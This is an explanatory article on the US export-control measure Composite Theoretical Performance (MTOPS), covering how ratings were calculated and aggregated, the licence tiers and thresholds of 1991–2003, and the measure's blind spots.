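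It often made sense for the manufacturer to do the calculation, since it had the necessary information. Intel published CTP ratings for its Itanium processors even after the United States had dropped the measure, for customers in countries that still required it. The eight ratings in its table all equal the clock rate in megahertz multiplied by either 30.5 or 60.5. The Itanium 9720, for example, runs at 1,730 MHz and is rated at 52,765 MTOPS, exactly 30.5 times its clock rate. The 9750 and the 9560 both run at 2,530 MHz, but the 9750 is rated at 77,165 MTOPS and the 9560 at 153,065 because the 9560 has twice as many cores. Once someone had worked out the elements in a design, they could rate a faster version of it with a single multiplication.

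Working out which elements could operate at the same time was harder. The exporter had to assume simultaneous operation if the manufacturer claimed it in a manual or brochure for the computer, so such a claim could raise the computer's rating. Omitting the claim did not guarantee a lower rating, because the exporter also had to examine the hardware.

If the elements could not all run at the same time, the exporter had to find the combination that gave the highest CTP. The Bureau of Export Administration prescribed writing a sequence of instructions that started the slowest element first and the fastest last, within the hardware's limits on overlapping operations. The exporter then noted which elements were busy in each cycle. Any group that was busy in the same cycle was a possible combination.

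Applied literally, this method could credit a processor with more operations than it could complete. Suppose a 100 MHz processor can start only one operation per cycle. A 64-bit floating-point addition takes one cycle, and a multiplication takes two, with no pipeline. If the multiplier starts in the first cycle and the adder starts in the second, both are busy during the second cycle, so both count. The adder has a TP of 100 and the multiplier a TP of 50. The CTP is therefore 100 + 0.75 × 50, or 137.5 million operations a second, but the processor can start only 100 million.

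Bell's objection that no machine could deliver its CTP is correct for a processor like this, but not for all machines. The processor with three elements can reach its rating if its units stay busy.

Which combination was busiest could also determine whether a computer needed individual approval for export. If the fixed-point adder in that processor could not run alongside the two floating-point units, the rating would be 175 MTOPS instead of 200. In a 140 MHz version, it would be 245 instead of 280. Under the 1994 rule, exporters could ship computers of up to 260 MTOPS to most destinations under a general licence, so the 140 MHz version would need individual approval for those destinations only if the adder could run alongside the floating-point units.

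The U.S. Department of Commerce published a guide to calculating CTP in November 1991. For a simple processor, an official could check the result against the manufacturer's manual, but this became harder as designs grew more complex. In 2006 the department acknowledged that some calculations had required confidential details of a computer's design, and that experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value even with those details.

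## How the formula combined many processors

Once an exporter had the TP of every computing element in a machine, the third step was to combine them into one rating:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + C3 × TP3 + … + Cn × TPn

TP1 is the rating of the fastest element, TP2 that of the next fastest, and so on. Each C is an aggregation coefficient, the fraction of an additional element's rating that counted toward the total. The Bureau of Export Administration, in its 1994 instructions, based the coefficients on "the strength of the interconnection" between elements. In practice, they depended on whether the elements shared a memory, how many there were, and how fast the links between them were.

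The order mattered because only the first element counted in full. With a coefficient of 0.75, elements of 400 and 100 MTOPS gave 400 + 75, or 475. In the opposite order they would have given 100 + 300, or 400. If two elements had the same TP but different coefficients, the exporter put the one with the larger coefficient first, which also raised the rating.

### Processors that shared a memory

When elements shared a memory, every C was 0.75, as under PDR, no matter how many elements there were. Elements shared a memory if they had access to a common segment of solid-state memory, whether main memory, a cache or other internal memory. Disks, tapes and RAM disks (memory chips that a computer treats as a disk) did not count.

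When every coefficient is 0.75, the formula reduces to three-quarters of the sum of all the TPs plus a quarter of the largest. The sum is over elements rather than processors, which matters when each processor has several elements. The 100 MHz processor in the earlier example had elements of 100, 100 and 33.3 MTOPS and a rating of 200. Four of them sharing a memory have twelve elements with a combined TP of 933.3, so the machine rates 0.75 × 933.3 + 25, or 725 MTOPS. Each processor after the first adds 175 MTOPS, which is 87.5 percent of its own rating rather than 75 percent because that rating already discounted two of its three elements.

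The multipliers in Intel's Itanium ratings, 30.5 and 60.5, fit this pattern. Each is three-quarters of the sum of all the elements, plus an extra quarter of the fastest one. Doubling the cores doubled the first part from 30 to 60, but the second part stayed at 0.5.

### A concession for small machines

Three-quarters was a generous allowance for processors that had to take turns at the memory. For small machines of this kind, the exporter could use a lower coefficient:

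C = 0.75 ÷ m

Here m is the number of elements, or groups of elements, sharing access to the memory. The exporter could use this version only if the ordinary method gave no more than 194 MTOPS for the whole machine. The machine also had to meet three conditions:

- No element or group had a TP above 30 MTOPS.
- All of them reached main memory over a single channel.
- Only one of them could use that channel at a time.

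Suppose four elements of 30 MTOPS share a memory in this way. The ordinary method gives 30 + 3 × 22.5, or 97.5 MTOPS. With the lower coefficient of 0.1875, the rating falls to 46.9. Adding more elements hardly raises it: eight rate 49.7, and no number could reach 52.5, which is 1.75 times the rating of one element. This reasonably describes processors that have to take turns using one memory, since adding processors doesn't make the memory faster.

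The ceiling, however, caused a sudden jump in the official rating. Eight elements rate 187.5 MTOPS by the ordinary method, so they qualify for the concession and are officially rated at 49.7. A ninth element brings the ordinary figure to 210, and the concession no longer applies. The official rating therefore rises to 210, even though the ninth element has to wait for the memory just as the other eight do.

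The ceiling of 194 came from licensing policy, not engineering. It was just below the old supercomputer threshold of 195, so the concession could never exempt a machine that the ordinary method classed as a supercomputer. The Bureau of Export Administration left the ceiling at 194 in the same rule that raised the threshold to 1,500. It was still 194 in the 2001 text of *Category 4*, by which time computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS needed a licence for only seven countries.

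### Processors with separate memories

If the elements had separate memories, their coefficients fell as the machine grew. The last column of the table below gives the running total for a machine with 100-MTOPS elements and links fast enough to avoid any further discount.

| Position in the list | Coefficient | Rating at the end of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 | 2,425 |
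| 33 to 64 | 0.60 | 4,345 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 | 12,985 |
| 257 and above | 0.30 | 36,025 (at 1,024 elements) |

The exporter then multiplied each coefficient by a factor, k, for the speed of the links:

k = S ÷ 20, up to a maximum of 1

S was the sum of the maximum data rates of all channels connected to an element, in megabytes per second (Mbyte/s). An element with a single 5 Mbyte/s link had a k of 0.25, so in the second band it contributed 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 percent, of its TP. An element with four such links had a k of 1 and contributed the full 75 percent.

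If an element or group had a TP above 50 MTOPS, the exporter did not apply k to elements 2 to 12, which kept their coefficient of 0.75 even with very slow links. A manufacturer therefore couldn't lower the rating of a dozen powerful processors by connecting them badly. This exception also created another jump in the rating. Twelve elements of 50 MTOPS with links of 2 Mbyte/s rate 50 + 11 × 3.75, or 91 MTOPS. Twelve elements of 51 MTOPS with the same links rate 51 + 11 × 38.25, or 472 MTOPS. Making each processor 2 percent faster multiplied the rating by about five and took the machine past the 1994 general-licence limit of 260 MTOPS.

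Many machines combined both arrangements, with processors sharing a memory within each cluster and links connecting the clusters. To rate these machines, the exporter first combined the elements within each cluster by the shared-memory rule, then treated each cluster as a single item and combined the clusters by the rule for separate memories.

In the second stage, the exporter still counted elements rather than groups, and the position of a group's first element determined the group's coefficient. The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a machine with three elements per group. Its 22nd group contains elements 64, 65 and 66, and because element 64 is in the band from 33 to 64, the whole group gets a coefficient of 0.60.

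The formula counted the computing elements inside each processor, so a processor's internal design affected how quickly the coefficients fell. A machine with 1,024 processors of 200 MTOPS each, separate memories and fast links would be rated at 72,050 MTOPS if each processor had one element. If each processor had the same 200 MTOPS rating but three elements, as in the 100 MHz example, the machine would have 3,072 elements. Its rating would drop to 65,060 MTOPS because the coefficients would start to fall after the 11th processor instead of the 32nd.

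### The same 1,024 processors, rated six ways

A machine with 1,024 single-element processors of 100 MTOPS each shows how much depended on the way the processors were connected.

| Arrangement | CTP in MTOPS | Share of the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, with no discount | 102,400 | 100% |
| One shared memory | 76,825 | 75% |
| Separate memories, links of 20 Mbyte/s or more | 36,025 | 35% |
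| Groups of four sharing a memory, 20 Mbyte/s or more per group | 29,331 | 29% |
| Separate memories, links of 5 Mbyte/s | 9,700 | 9% |
| Local area network | 100 | 0.1% |

The figure for 5 Mbyte/s links includes the exception for fast elements. The first processor counts for 100 and the next eleven for 75 each, which makes 925. The other 1,012 would contribute 35,100 with fast links, but at 5 Mbyte/s they contribute a quarter of that, or 8,775, bringing the total to 9,700.

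For any link speed up to 20 Mbyte/s, the 1,024-processor machine has a rating of 925 + 35,100 × k. Goodman and colleagues give the rating of a 16-processor Cray C90, one of the most powerful supercomputers of the early 1990s, as 21,125 MTOPS. The 1,024-processor machine would rank above the C90 with links faster than about 11.5 Mbyte/s and below it with slower ones.

The type of memory made less difference in small machines. Up to 32 elements, separate memories with fast links got the same coefficient of 0.75 as a shared memory. Both designs needed 20 of these processors to reach the 1994 supercomputer threshold of 1,500 MTOPS, while separate memories with 5 Mbyte/s links needed 46. Lawrence's sixteen-processor hypercube would have counted as 12.25 processors under CTP if its links were fast enough.

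In the row for groups of four, the grouped machine has the lower rating, even though processors that share a memory can exchange data more easily. Its rating is lower because the second discount is applied after the first. Four processors of 100 MTOPS that share a memory become a group of 325, and the exporter then multiplies most of these groups by 0.30. If the four processors don't share memory, the exporter multiplies the full 400 by 0.30.

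Slow links reverse the result. If each processor keeps its own 5 Mbyte/s link to the rest of the machine, a group of four has links totalling 20 Mbyte/s, and its k is 1. The grouped machine still rates 29,331, about three times the ungrouped machine's 9,700.

Exporters also had to recalculate when a customer enlarged a machine. Joining two of the 1,024-processor machines with fast links gives 66,745 MTOPS, less than the 72,050 from adding their separate ratings, because every processor in the second machine now has a coefficient of 0.30. The Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, warned exporters in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* that a system's CTP is "not always an arithmetic summation" of its components' ratings. A licence application had to state the rating of the final configuration, including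 any equipment the customer already had.

### How far the interconnect counted

CTP counted interconnect speed, although critics often said that it ignored the interconnect. Below the 20 Mbyte/s limit, every additional megabyte per second raised the rating of the 1,024-processor machine by 1,755 MTOPS, more than the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, therefore overstates the problem when it lists "interconnection methods" among the factors that MTOPS did not account for.

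The criticism is correct above the limit. Links of 20, 200 and 2,000 Mbyte/s all had a k of 1, so a manufacturer could make the interconnect a hundred times faster without changing the rating. The limit was soon low by commercial standards. *Changing High Performance Computer Technology Is Making Export Control More Difficult*, written in the late 1990s by the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, counts at least seven competing network technologies that ran at 100 Mbyte/s or more.

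The limit also did not depend on processor speed. A 20 Mbyte/s link carries 2.5 million 64-bit numbers a second, so a processor rated at 100 MTOPS could receive one number for every 40 operations. According to GAO, the industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS microprocessor by the autumn of 2000. With the same link, that chip would receive one number for every 2,440 operations, but the formula would still treat the connection as perfect. As processors improved, the discount meant for weakly connected machines applied to fewer of them.

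The formula did not account for latency. Two machines with the same data rates got the same k even if messages took a thousand times as long to arrive in one of them, a delay that would seriously slow programs that exchange many short messages.

The formula also left out the layout of the links. In a hypercube of 1,024 processors, each processor has links to ten others, and a message can reach any destination in at most ten steps. In a ring of the same size, each processor has links to two others, and a message may need as many as 512 steps. If the hypercube's links run at 2 Mbyte/s and the ring's at 10 Mbyte/s, both machines have an S of 20 and a rating of 36,025.

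The discounts were the same for every program because the rating could not depend on software. A codebreaker can divide a search for an encryption key among 1,024 processors that hardly need to communicate. For that job, the machine's performance is close to the plain sum of its processors' ratings, 102,400 MTOPS, which is nearly three times its own rating of 36,025. A program that cannot be divided runs on one processor, so the machine performs at only 100 MTOPS. The machine's rating lies between these extremes, but it is not based on any particular kind of work.

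For most of their tests, Bailey and colleagues had proposed multiplying one processor's score by the number of processors. By that method, the 1,024-processor machine would rate 102,400. CTP was stricter than their proposal about a processor's peak speed, which it counted in full, but more lenient about large numbers of processors. The leniency was the greater risk for export control because it underrated the codebreaking ability of large machines.

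At a meeting sponsored by the Defense Department in December 1997, specialists from government, industry and universities concluded that MTOPS was still effective for a single computing element. According to GAO, they thought modest refinements were possible in this third step, for systems that combined many elements.

By 2001, *Category 4* also had a separate entry controlling equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, over 60 times the speed at which k reached its maximum. The entry did not cover internal connections, such as the backplane that joins the circuit boards in a cabinet, so it did little to make up for the limit on k within a single large machine.

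### Computers joined by a network

The last row of the table follows from a rule about which connections counted. Exporters were not to combine the ratings of elements connected by a local area network (the kind that links computers in an office), a wide area network, shared input/output devices or controllers, or any connection that relied on software to carry the communication. They had to combine the ratings of elements that shared a memory and were specially designed to improve performance by working together, and those of separate memories and processors that worked simultaneously through specially designed hardware.

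It was debatable how these definitions applied to fast commercial networks, which could connect ordinary computers almost as well as purpose-built hardware. The U.S. Department of Commerce addressed such networks in its 2006 guide to the measure that replaced CTP, and described its approach as consistent with past practice under CTP. Under this approach, exporters did not have to combine the performance of computers connected by industry-standard networks that attached to the input/output system, such as Ethernet, Myrinet and InfiniBand, so a cluster of this kind had the rating of its fastest single computer. Exporters did have to combine the performance of computers connected by proprietary high-performance networks, such as SGI's NUMAlink and IBM's HPS.

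Whether the formula combined processors into a single rating depended on the type of network connecting them rather than its speed. It rated 1,024 processors of 100 MTOPS each as one computer of 9,700 MTOPS if they were connected by proprietary links of 5 Mbyte/s, but as 1,024 separate computers if they were connected by a commercial network of 100 Mbyte/s.

One practical argument for leaving networks out was that a customer can connect computers after delivery, so an exporter who sells ten workstations does not know whether they will ever work on the same problem. Specialists from manufacturers and government agencies gave a technical reason when they discussed performance measures in October 1997. According to the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, most of them saw a fundamental difference between a single vendor's parallel machine, supplied with software to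 make its processors cooperate, and a collection of networked computers. They estimated that writing the software to use a large network to its full potential would take several years. But they also said that some problems would run easily on such a network, and for those problems the exclusion left usable computing power uncounted.

Goodman and colleagues had called the lack of a rating for networked systems "a technicality that avoids, but does not resolve" the problem. They argued that what mattered was whether a given network could do a given job, and better links and software were already blurring the distinction between a network and an integrated parallel machine.

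Clusters of ordinary computers left a serious gap in the controls, because a buyer could keep every purchase below the licence limit and then exceed it by connecting the machines. By 2000, according to GAO, people had built clusters from readily available parts with a performance of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, while a single computer needed a licence for countries such as Russia and China only above 28,000 MTOPS.

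Los Alamos National Laboratory had shown how easy this was in April 1998, when it built a cluster called Avalon in four days for $150,000, using 70 Alpha processors and other commodity parts. The Select Committee gives its performance as 37,905 MTOPS. That is exactly 70 times 541.5, so it appears to be a sum rather than a CTP calculated by the rules. With each processor counted as one element, the formula would have given about 25,000 MTOPS if Avalon's network had qualified as specially designed hardware with links of at least 20 Mbyte/s. With the network excluded, the rating was that of a single processor, about 540 MTOPS.

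## How a rating became a licence requirement

A CTP rating had no legal effect until someone compared it with the levels in the export regulations. From January 1996, exporters made that comparison. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), they had to work out whether they needed a licence from the computer's rating, the buyer and the intended use. The government issued 395 computer licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997.

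### One machine in the summer of 2001

Suppose a manufacturer had foreign orders in the summer of 2001 for the machine with 1,024 processors, separate memories and fast links, which rates 36,025 MTOPS. Under Category 4 of the control list, a computer of 6,500 MTOPS or less needed no licence for export to most of the world. This machine exceeds that level, so the manufacturer would need a licence or a licence exception, a standing permission that exporters can use without applying. The exception for fast computers was License Exception CTP, named after the measure. A company that used it certified on its export documents that the sale met the conditions.

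The main condition was a limit on the rating, and this limit depended on the destination. Officials had sorted countries into tiers according to their membership of non-proliferation agreements, their relations with the United States and the risk that a computer would end up with someone else. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) reduced the four tiers to three by merging Tier 2 into Tier 1.

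| Tier | Examples | Individual licence needed | The 36,025 MTOPS machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Brazil, South Korea | At no rating | Exception |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 85,000 MTOPS | Exception |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | From 6 MTOPS | Licence, normally refused |

The 6 MTOPS level had been in the rules since at least 1994 and was roughly the speed of a 386. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least a thousand times as fast, so almost any computer needed a licence for export to the seven countries. The level made little difference for Cuba, Iran, Iraq and Libya, because wider embargoes covered nearly all goods.

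Even if a computer's rating was within the limit, the exporter needed a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use the machine for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence.

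Between 1996 and 2000, the limit also depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. A civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country could receive computers rated up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but for a military buyer the limit was 2,000. GAO pointed out that a company selling to China might not be able to tell the two apart without information that only the US government had. The government abolished the distinction in October 2000 for a different reason. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the distinction had depended on eight-processor computers being harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, and this was no longer true.

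The rating also affected the conditions attached to a licence. When the Tier 3 limit was 190,000 MTOPS, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to expect a security safeguard plan, a set of restrictions that the buyer had to sign. About 90 percent of licences for Tier 3 countries came with a standard plan. For a military buyer, a university or a computer with a particularly high CTP, the buyer's government usually had to certify the plan as well. Applicants also had to identify anyone who would use the machine remotely, because remote users could run programs on a computer without having it shipped to them.

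### Upgrades

Buyers could expand many computers after delivery. In March 1994, Silicon Graphics sold its PowerChallenge with two processors for $128,000 and with eighteen for $1.2 million. If exporters had rated each shipment separately, a customer could have bought a small machine and then expanded it past the limit through shipments that were each below it.

To prevent this, officials judged an upgrade by the final configuration. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a customer who already had a 69,000 MTOPS system and wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS. The exporter had to put the total, 209,000, on the application. Each part was below the limit of 190,000, but the enlarged system was above it.

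The example simply adds the two ratings, although the same guidance warns that this does not always work. The difference between the plain sum and the formula's result could decide whether the upgrade needed a licence. Suppose both parts consist of single-element processors of 1,000 MTOPS each, with separate memories and fast links. It takes 121 processors to reach about 69,000 MTOPS and 290 to reach about 140,000. All 411 together rate only about 176,000, which is under the limit, because every processor after the 256th counts at 30 percent. If the processors in each part shared a memory, 92 would reach about 69,000 and 186 about 140,000. All 278 sharing one memory would rate 208,750, almost exactly the plain sum.

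From 26 February 2001, a company needed a licence to ship parts if it knew they would take an existing computer in a Tier 3 country past the limit. But a manufacturer might not know if a customer bought processor boards from a dealer and installed them. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had upgraded American computers in violation of the rules, and the agencies provided none. This is weak evidence that no violations occurred, since such upgrades would be hard to detect.

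One proposal in 1998 was to rate every computer at the largest size it could reach. This would have covered computers enlarged after export, but it would also have put the two-processor PowerChallenge under the same controls as the eighteen-processor one, even if the customer never added processors.

### The levels from 1991 to 2003

The table lists the main levels and what each one governed. Some defined which computers counted as supercomputers, which were subject to special safeguards, and others set the limit for exports without an individual licence.

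| Date | Level in MTOPS | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputer definition agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputer definition |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | Limit without a licence, Tier 2 |
| | 7,000 | The same, civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| | 2,000 | The same, military buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| | 6,500 | Military buyers in Tier 3 |
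| October 2000 | 45,000 | Tier 2 (previously 33,000) |
| | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 (previously 20,000 for civilians) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3; no limit for the former Tier 2 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | General level on the control list |

The last two rows differ in procedure. In March 2002, the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) let companies export computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 under License Exception CTP. BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that companies would no longer need even the exception for such computers, unless they were selling to embargoed or sanctioned countries.

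The limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China rose from 7,000 in January 1996 to 190,000 in March 2002. That is a 27-fold increase in just over six years, or about 72 percent a year, so the limit doubled roughly every 15 months. Measuring from 195 in 1991 to the same 2002 limit gives a 974-fold increase, or about 90 percent a year, but this comparison is less fair because 195 was the definition of a supercomputer and 190,000 was a limit for one group of countries.

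Single processors improved more slowly. Goodman and colleagues give clock rates of 20 MHz for a leading microprocessor of about 1989 and 200 to 300 MHz for those of 1995, an increase of roughly 50 percent a year. The ratings of Intel's processors rose by around 55 percent a year, from about 6 MTOPS for the 386, introduced in 1985, to about 6,500 for the first Itanium, introduced in 2001. If the 1996 limit had followed chip speeds alone, it would have reached about 100,000 MTOPS by March 2002 instead of 190,000.

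Much of the remaining growth came from putting more processors in one machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that the Itanium prompted the 2002 increase, because a popular server with 32 of the chips would rate 190,000 MTOPS. Officials based the limit on the computers that companies commonly sold, which were gaining faster processors and more of them.

The limit rose unevenly. For civilian buyers in Tier 3, it stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, long enough for chips to become more than four times as fast at their long-run rate of improvement. It then rose nearly sevenfold between October 2000 and March 2002. Congress had also required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a set level to Tier 3. The president could raise that level, but the change took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. If performance grew 72 percent a year, a level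 that was right on the day of the report would be about 23 percent too low when it took effect.

### How the Stanford study chose a level

Officials based the 1996 limits largely on a study by Goodman and colleagues, which the government had commissioned the year before. The researchers looked for a range of possible limits. A limit below the range would control computers that buyers could get anyway, while a limit above it would remove controls from computers needed for important military work.

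The lower bound was the performance of the faster of two machines: the most powerful computer that countries of concern could get from sources outside Western control, and the most powerful Western computer that governments could no longer track. Russian, Chinese and Indian machines had fallen behind, so the Western computer set the bound.

To judge whether a computer was controllable, the researchers considered its size, its age, how easily customers could enlarge it, how many were in use, whether dealers sold it and how much the smallest version cost. A liquid-cooled supercomputer that only the manufacturer could install was easy to track. The Silicon Graphics Challenge was harder to track because it was small and sold through dealers, several thousand were in use, and customers could add processors themselves. They assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after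 going on sale, when a second-hand market had developed. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, rising to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997.

For the upper bound, the researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and used the minimum requirements from their interviews where they had them. A large number of research and design applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so export controls could no longer keep the necessary computers from anyone. Above the lower bound, the requirements formed two clusters:

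- Between about 7,000 and 8,000 MTOPS were the development of acoustic sensors, the processing of radar images and infrared systems that search for threats to ships.
- From about 10,000 MTOPS upward were military weather forecasting, work on unmanned aircraft and the simulation of nuclear explosions by countries with test data.

Any level between the lower bound and the first cluster was therefore defensible. A government that wanted to control everything it could would choose 4,200 to 5,000. The researchers saw advantages in going up to 7,000, because this would release the computers needed for very few additional military applications and keep the level usable through 1996. They saw little reason to set the level between 7,000 and 10,000, which would give up the first cluster while control was still possible. They also suggested counting the computers in use at each rating. Ideally, a government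 would set the level above the ratings at which many customers bought machines and below those at which many military applications began.

Two of the 1996 limits, 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 10,000 for Tier 2, match these results. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was less than half the lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. A low limit can still make exporters examine a suspicious buyer more closely, but by the study's reasoning it could not stop that buyer from getting the computing power.

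GAO also criticized the evidence for the lower bound. The researchers had not calculated the cost of tracking computers, and their estimates of how many machines would be too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. They also acknowledged that some models might become uncontrollable after one year rather than the two they had assumed, in which case levels between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would start to go out of date in 1996. GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The study's lower bound depended on the resale of American machines, so this finding does not refute it, but the bound still relies on a judgement about how much resale the government could prevent.

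The method was meant to be repeated at least once a year, and it allowed for the possibility that the lower bound would rise above every important application, leaving no valid level for controls on computers. The researchers expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 MTOPS before 2000, above both clusters, although they also expected new applications to appear. When the Bureau of Export Administration chose 28,000 in October 2000, it justified the figure by the wide availability of computers up to that speed, which concerns only the lower bound. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO had likewise found that the government based its decisions to relax controls on availability rather than on an assessment of what the computers could do for a foreign military.

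### A stale level and a wrong ranking

The licence requirements for the 36,025 MTOPS machine changed, although its rating did not. In January 1996, it would have needed a licence for both South Korea and Russia. By the end of October 2000, it needed one only for Russia, and by the summer of 2001, for neither. The formula may have ranked it correctly against every other computer throughout, but the levels that triggered a licence requirement became outdated. A government can correct an outdated level by changing one number, but it has to keep doing so.

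Changing the limit does not help when the measure ranks two machines in the wrong order. With proprietary links of 5 Mbyte/s, the 1,024 processors rated 9,700 MTOPS, with the first twelve exempt from the discount for slow links. On a much faster commercial network, they counted as separate computers of 100 MTOPS each. Under the 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS, a civilian buyer in Russia needed a licence for the machine with the slow links but not for the parts of the faster cluster. Raising the limit to 12,300 in 1999 removed the inconsistency by releasing both, but no limit could have controlled the cluster and released the other machine.

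A new formula can correct how computers are ranked, which was one aim of the 2006 change, but it still needs a threshold, which will become outdated as computers improve. Regular reviews cannot make up for a poor formula. The Stanford researchers used MTOPS to express both the power of the most powerful computer whose export could not be controlled and the needs of each military application, so a review with newer data would repeat any error the formula made in rating either one.

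## What the rating left out: memory, data movement and sustained performance

Goodman and colleagues at Stanford knew that the levels they proposed in their 1995 study depended on CTP. In the last chapter, they argued that CTP's weaknesses came less from the formula than from the requirements its designers had set, above all that a rating should not depend on the buyer's application. They thought few people would defend the assumption that computers with equal ratings suit every task equally well, but CTP gave officials no basis for assuming anything else.

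### Features the formula omitted

One thing the rating left out was memory size. Goodman and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which NASA tried to run the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, eight test problems from aerodynamics, on Silicon Graphics workstations. Slightly over half of the programs were too big for any workstation NASA tried. *NAS Parallel Benchmark (Version 1.0) Results 11-96* (Saini and Bailey, 1996) lists problem sizes that help to explain why. One test uses a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 points, and storing a single 64-bit number for each point takes 134 Mbytes.

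A workstation with 32 Mbytes of memory had the same CTP as an otherwise identical one with 512 Mbytes. The one with less memory could keep part of the data on disk and might eventually produce the right answer, but Goodman and colleagues noted that the delay could make it unsuitable for the job.

Programs that exchange large amounts of data with disks or sensors also need fast input and output, and a long calculation needs a machine that will not break down partway through. CTP did not account for input and output speed, reliability, or whether a computer could guarantee a result by a deadline. Goodman and colleagues quote engineers at Mitre, an American defence research organisation, who found that the enormous network capacity of commercial parallel computers did not make their communication times predictable.

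Size and robustness mattered for computers that had to work in aircraft, ships and vehicles. In 1995 Cray Research was planning a 32-pound machine with a mailbox-sized chassis and a sustained speed of 20 gigaflops (20,000 Mflops). By CTP, it would be no more sensitive than a room-sized machine with equivalent processors.

The researchers also listed the interconnect's bandwidth and latency, though they acknowledged in a note that the formula partly accounted for bandwidth, counting it up to 20 Mbyte/s.

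### Two machines with a rating of 200 MTOPS

For most processors, memory speed had no effect on CTP, because exporters timed operations on numbers already in registers. Suppose two computers, A and B, both use the 100 MHz processor from the earlier example, which can complete one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication per cycle. Both have a CTP of 200 MTOPS and a peak of 200 Mflops. A's memory delivers 100 Mbyte/s and B's delivers 1,600 Mbyte/s.

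Both machines calculate a dot product, which means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in another and adding up the results. Each step takes one multiplication and one addition, and it needs two new 64-bit numbers, or 16 bytes. The running total stays in a register. If the lists are too long for the cache, the memory sets the pace:

| | Memory bandwidth | Steps per second | Speed | Share of peak |
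|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 Mbyte/s | 6.25 million | 12.5 Mflops | 6% |
| B | 1,600 Mbyte/s | 100 million | 200 Mflops | 100% |

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for any program:

highest possible speed = the smaller of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

This is the roofline model of Williams, Waterman and Patterson. A dot product does 2 operations for every 16 bytes, or only 0.125 per byte.

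Matrix multiplication does many more operations per number. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes about 2 million operations, but the two matrices and their product contain only 30,000 numbers, or 240,000 bytes. If the cache can hold all three, each number has to move between the memory and the processor only once. Even in A, that takes 2.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds at full speed. A can fetch data while it calculates, so both machines can come close to 200 Mflops. Their equal ratings are therefore about right for matrix multiplication, though wrong by a factor of 16 for dot products.

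This kind of error could put the wrong machine under export control. Raising A's clock rate to 140 MHz would bring its rating to 280 MTOPS, above the 1994 general-licence limit of 260, but A would still calculate long dot products at 12.5 Mflops. B would remain below the limit, although it does the same work 16 times as fast.

A rating based on peak can be too lenient as well as too cautious, even though A can never exceed its peak. This is because the Stanford researchers derived their thresholds from the ratings of machines that people actually used. If a laboratory had told them that A was the smallest computer that could run a certain military program, consisting mostly of dot products, they would have recorded a requirement of 200 MTOPS. A processor with the same memory and a peak of 12.5 Mflops could run the program just as quickly, but it would rate roughly 12.5 MTOPS, so a threshold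 of 200 would let it through.

A real chip could perform like either machine, depending on whether its data fit in its cache. *TFLOPS performance*, a description of a supercomputer with two Pentium Pro processors in each node, gives the 200 MHz version of the chip a peak of 200 Mflops for multiply-adds. Its 256-kilobyte second-level cache delivered 1,600 Mbyte/s, the same as the memory in B. Two lists of about 16,000 numbers each would fill that cache. Longer lists had to come over an external bus that carried 8 bytes per bus cycle. A 66 MHz bus would deliver 528 Mbyte/s, enough for 66 Mflops if one processor used it alone, or 33 Mflops each if both shared it.

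### Waiting for messages

Latency can slow a parallel computer in a similar way. Suppose two machines, C and D, each have 32 single-element processors of 100 MTOPS, with separate memories and links of at least 20 Mbyte/s. Both have a rating of 2,425 MTOPS. They run a simulation in which, at each step, every processor does 10,000 operations in 100 microseconds and then waits for a short message from a neighbour before starting the next step.

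In C, a message takes 10 microseconds to arrive, so each step takes 110 microseconds and the processors are busy 91 percent of the time. In D, a message takes 400 microseconds, so each step takes 500 microseconds and the processors are busy 20 percent of the time.

If the owners double the number of processors in each machine to 64, each processor has half as much work per step. A step on C then takes 60 microseconds, so the simulation runs 83 percent faster. A step on D takes 450 microseconds, so the simulation runs only 11 percent faster. Both machines' ratings rise by 79 percent, to 4,345 MTOPS.

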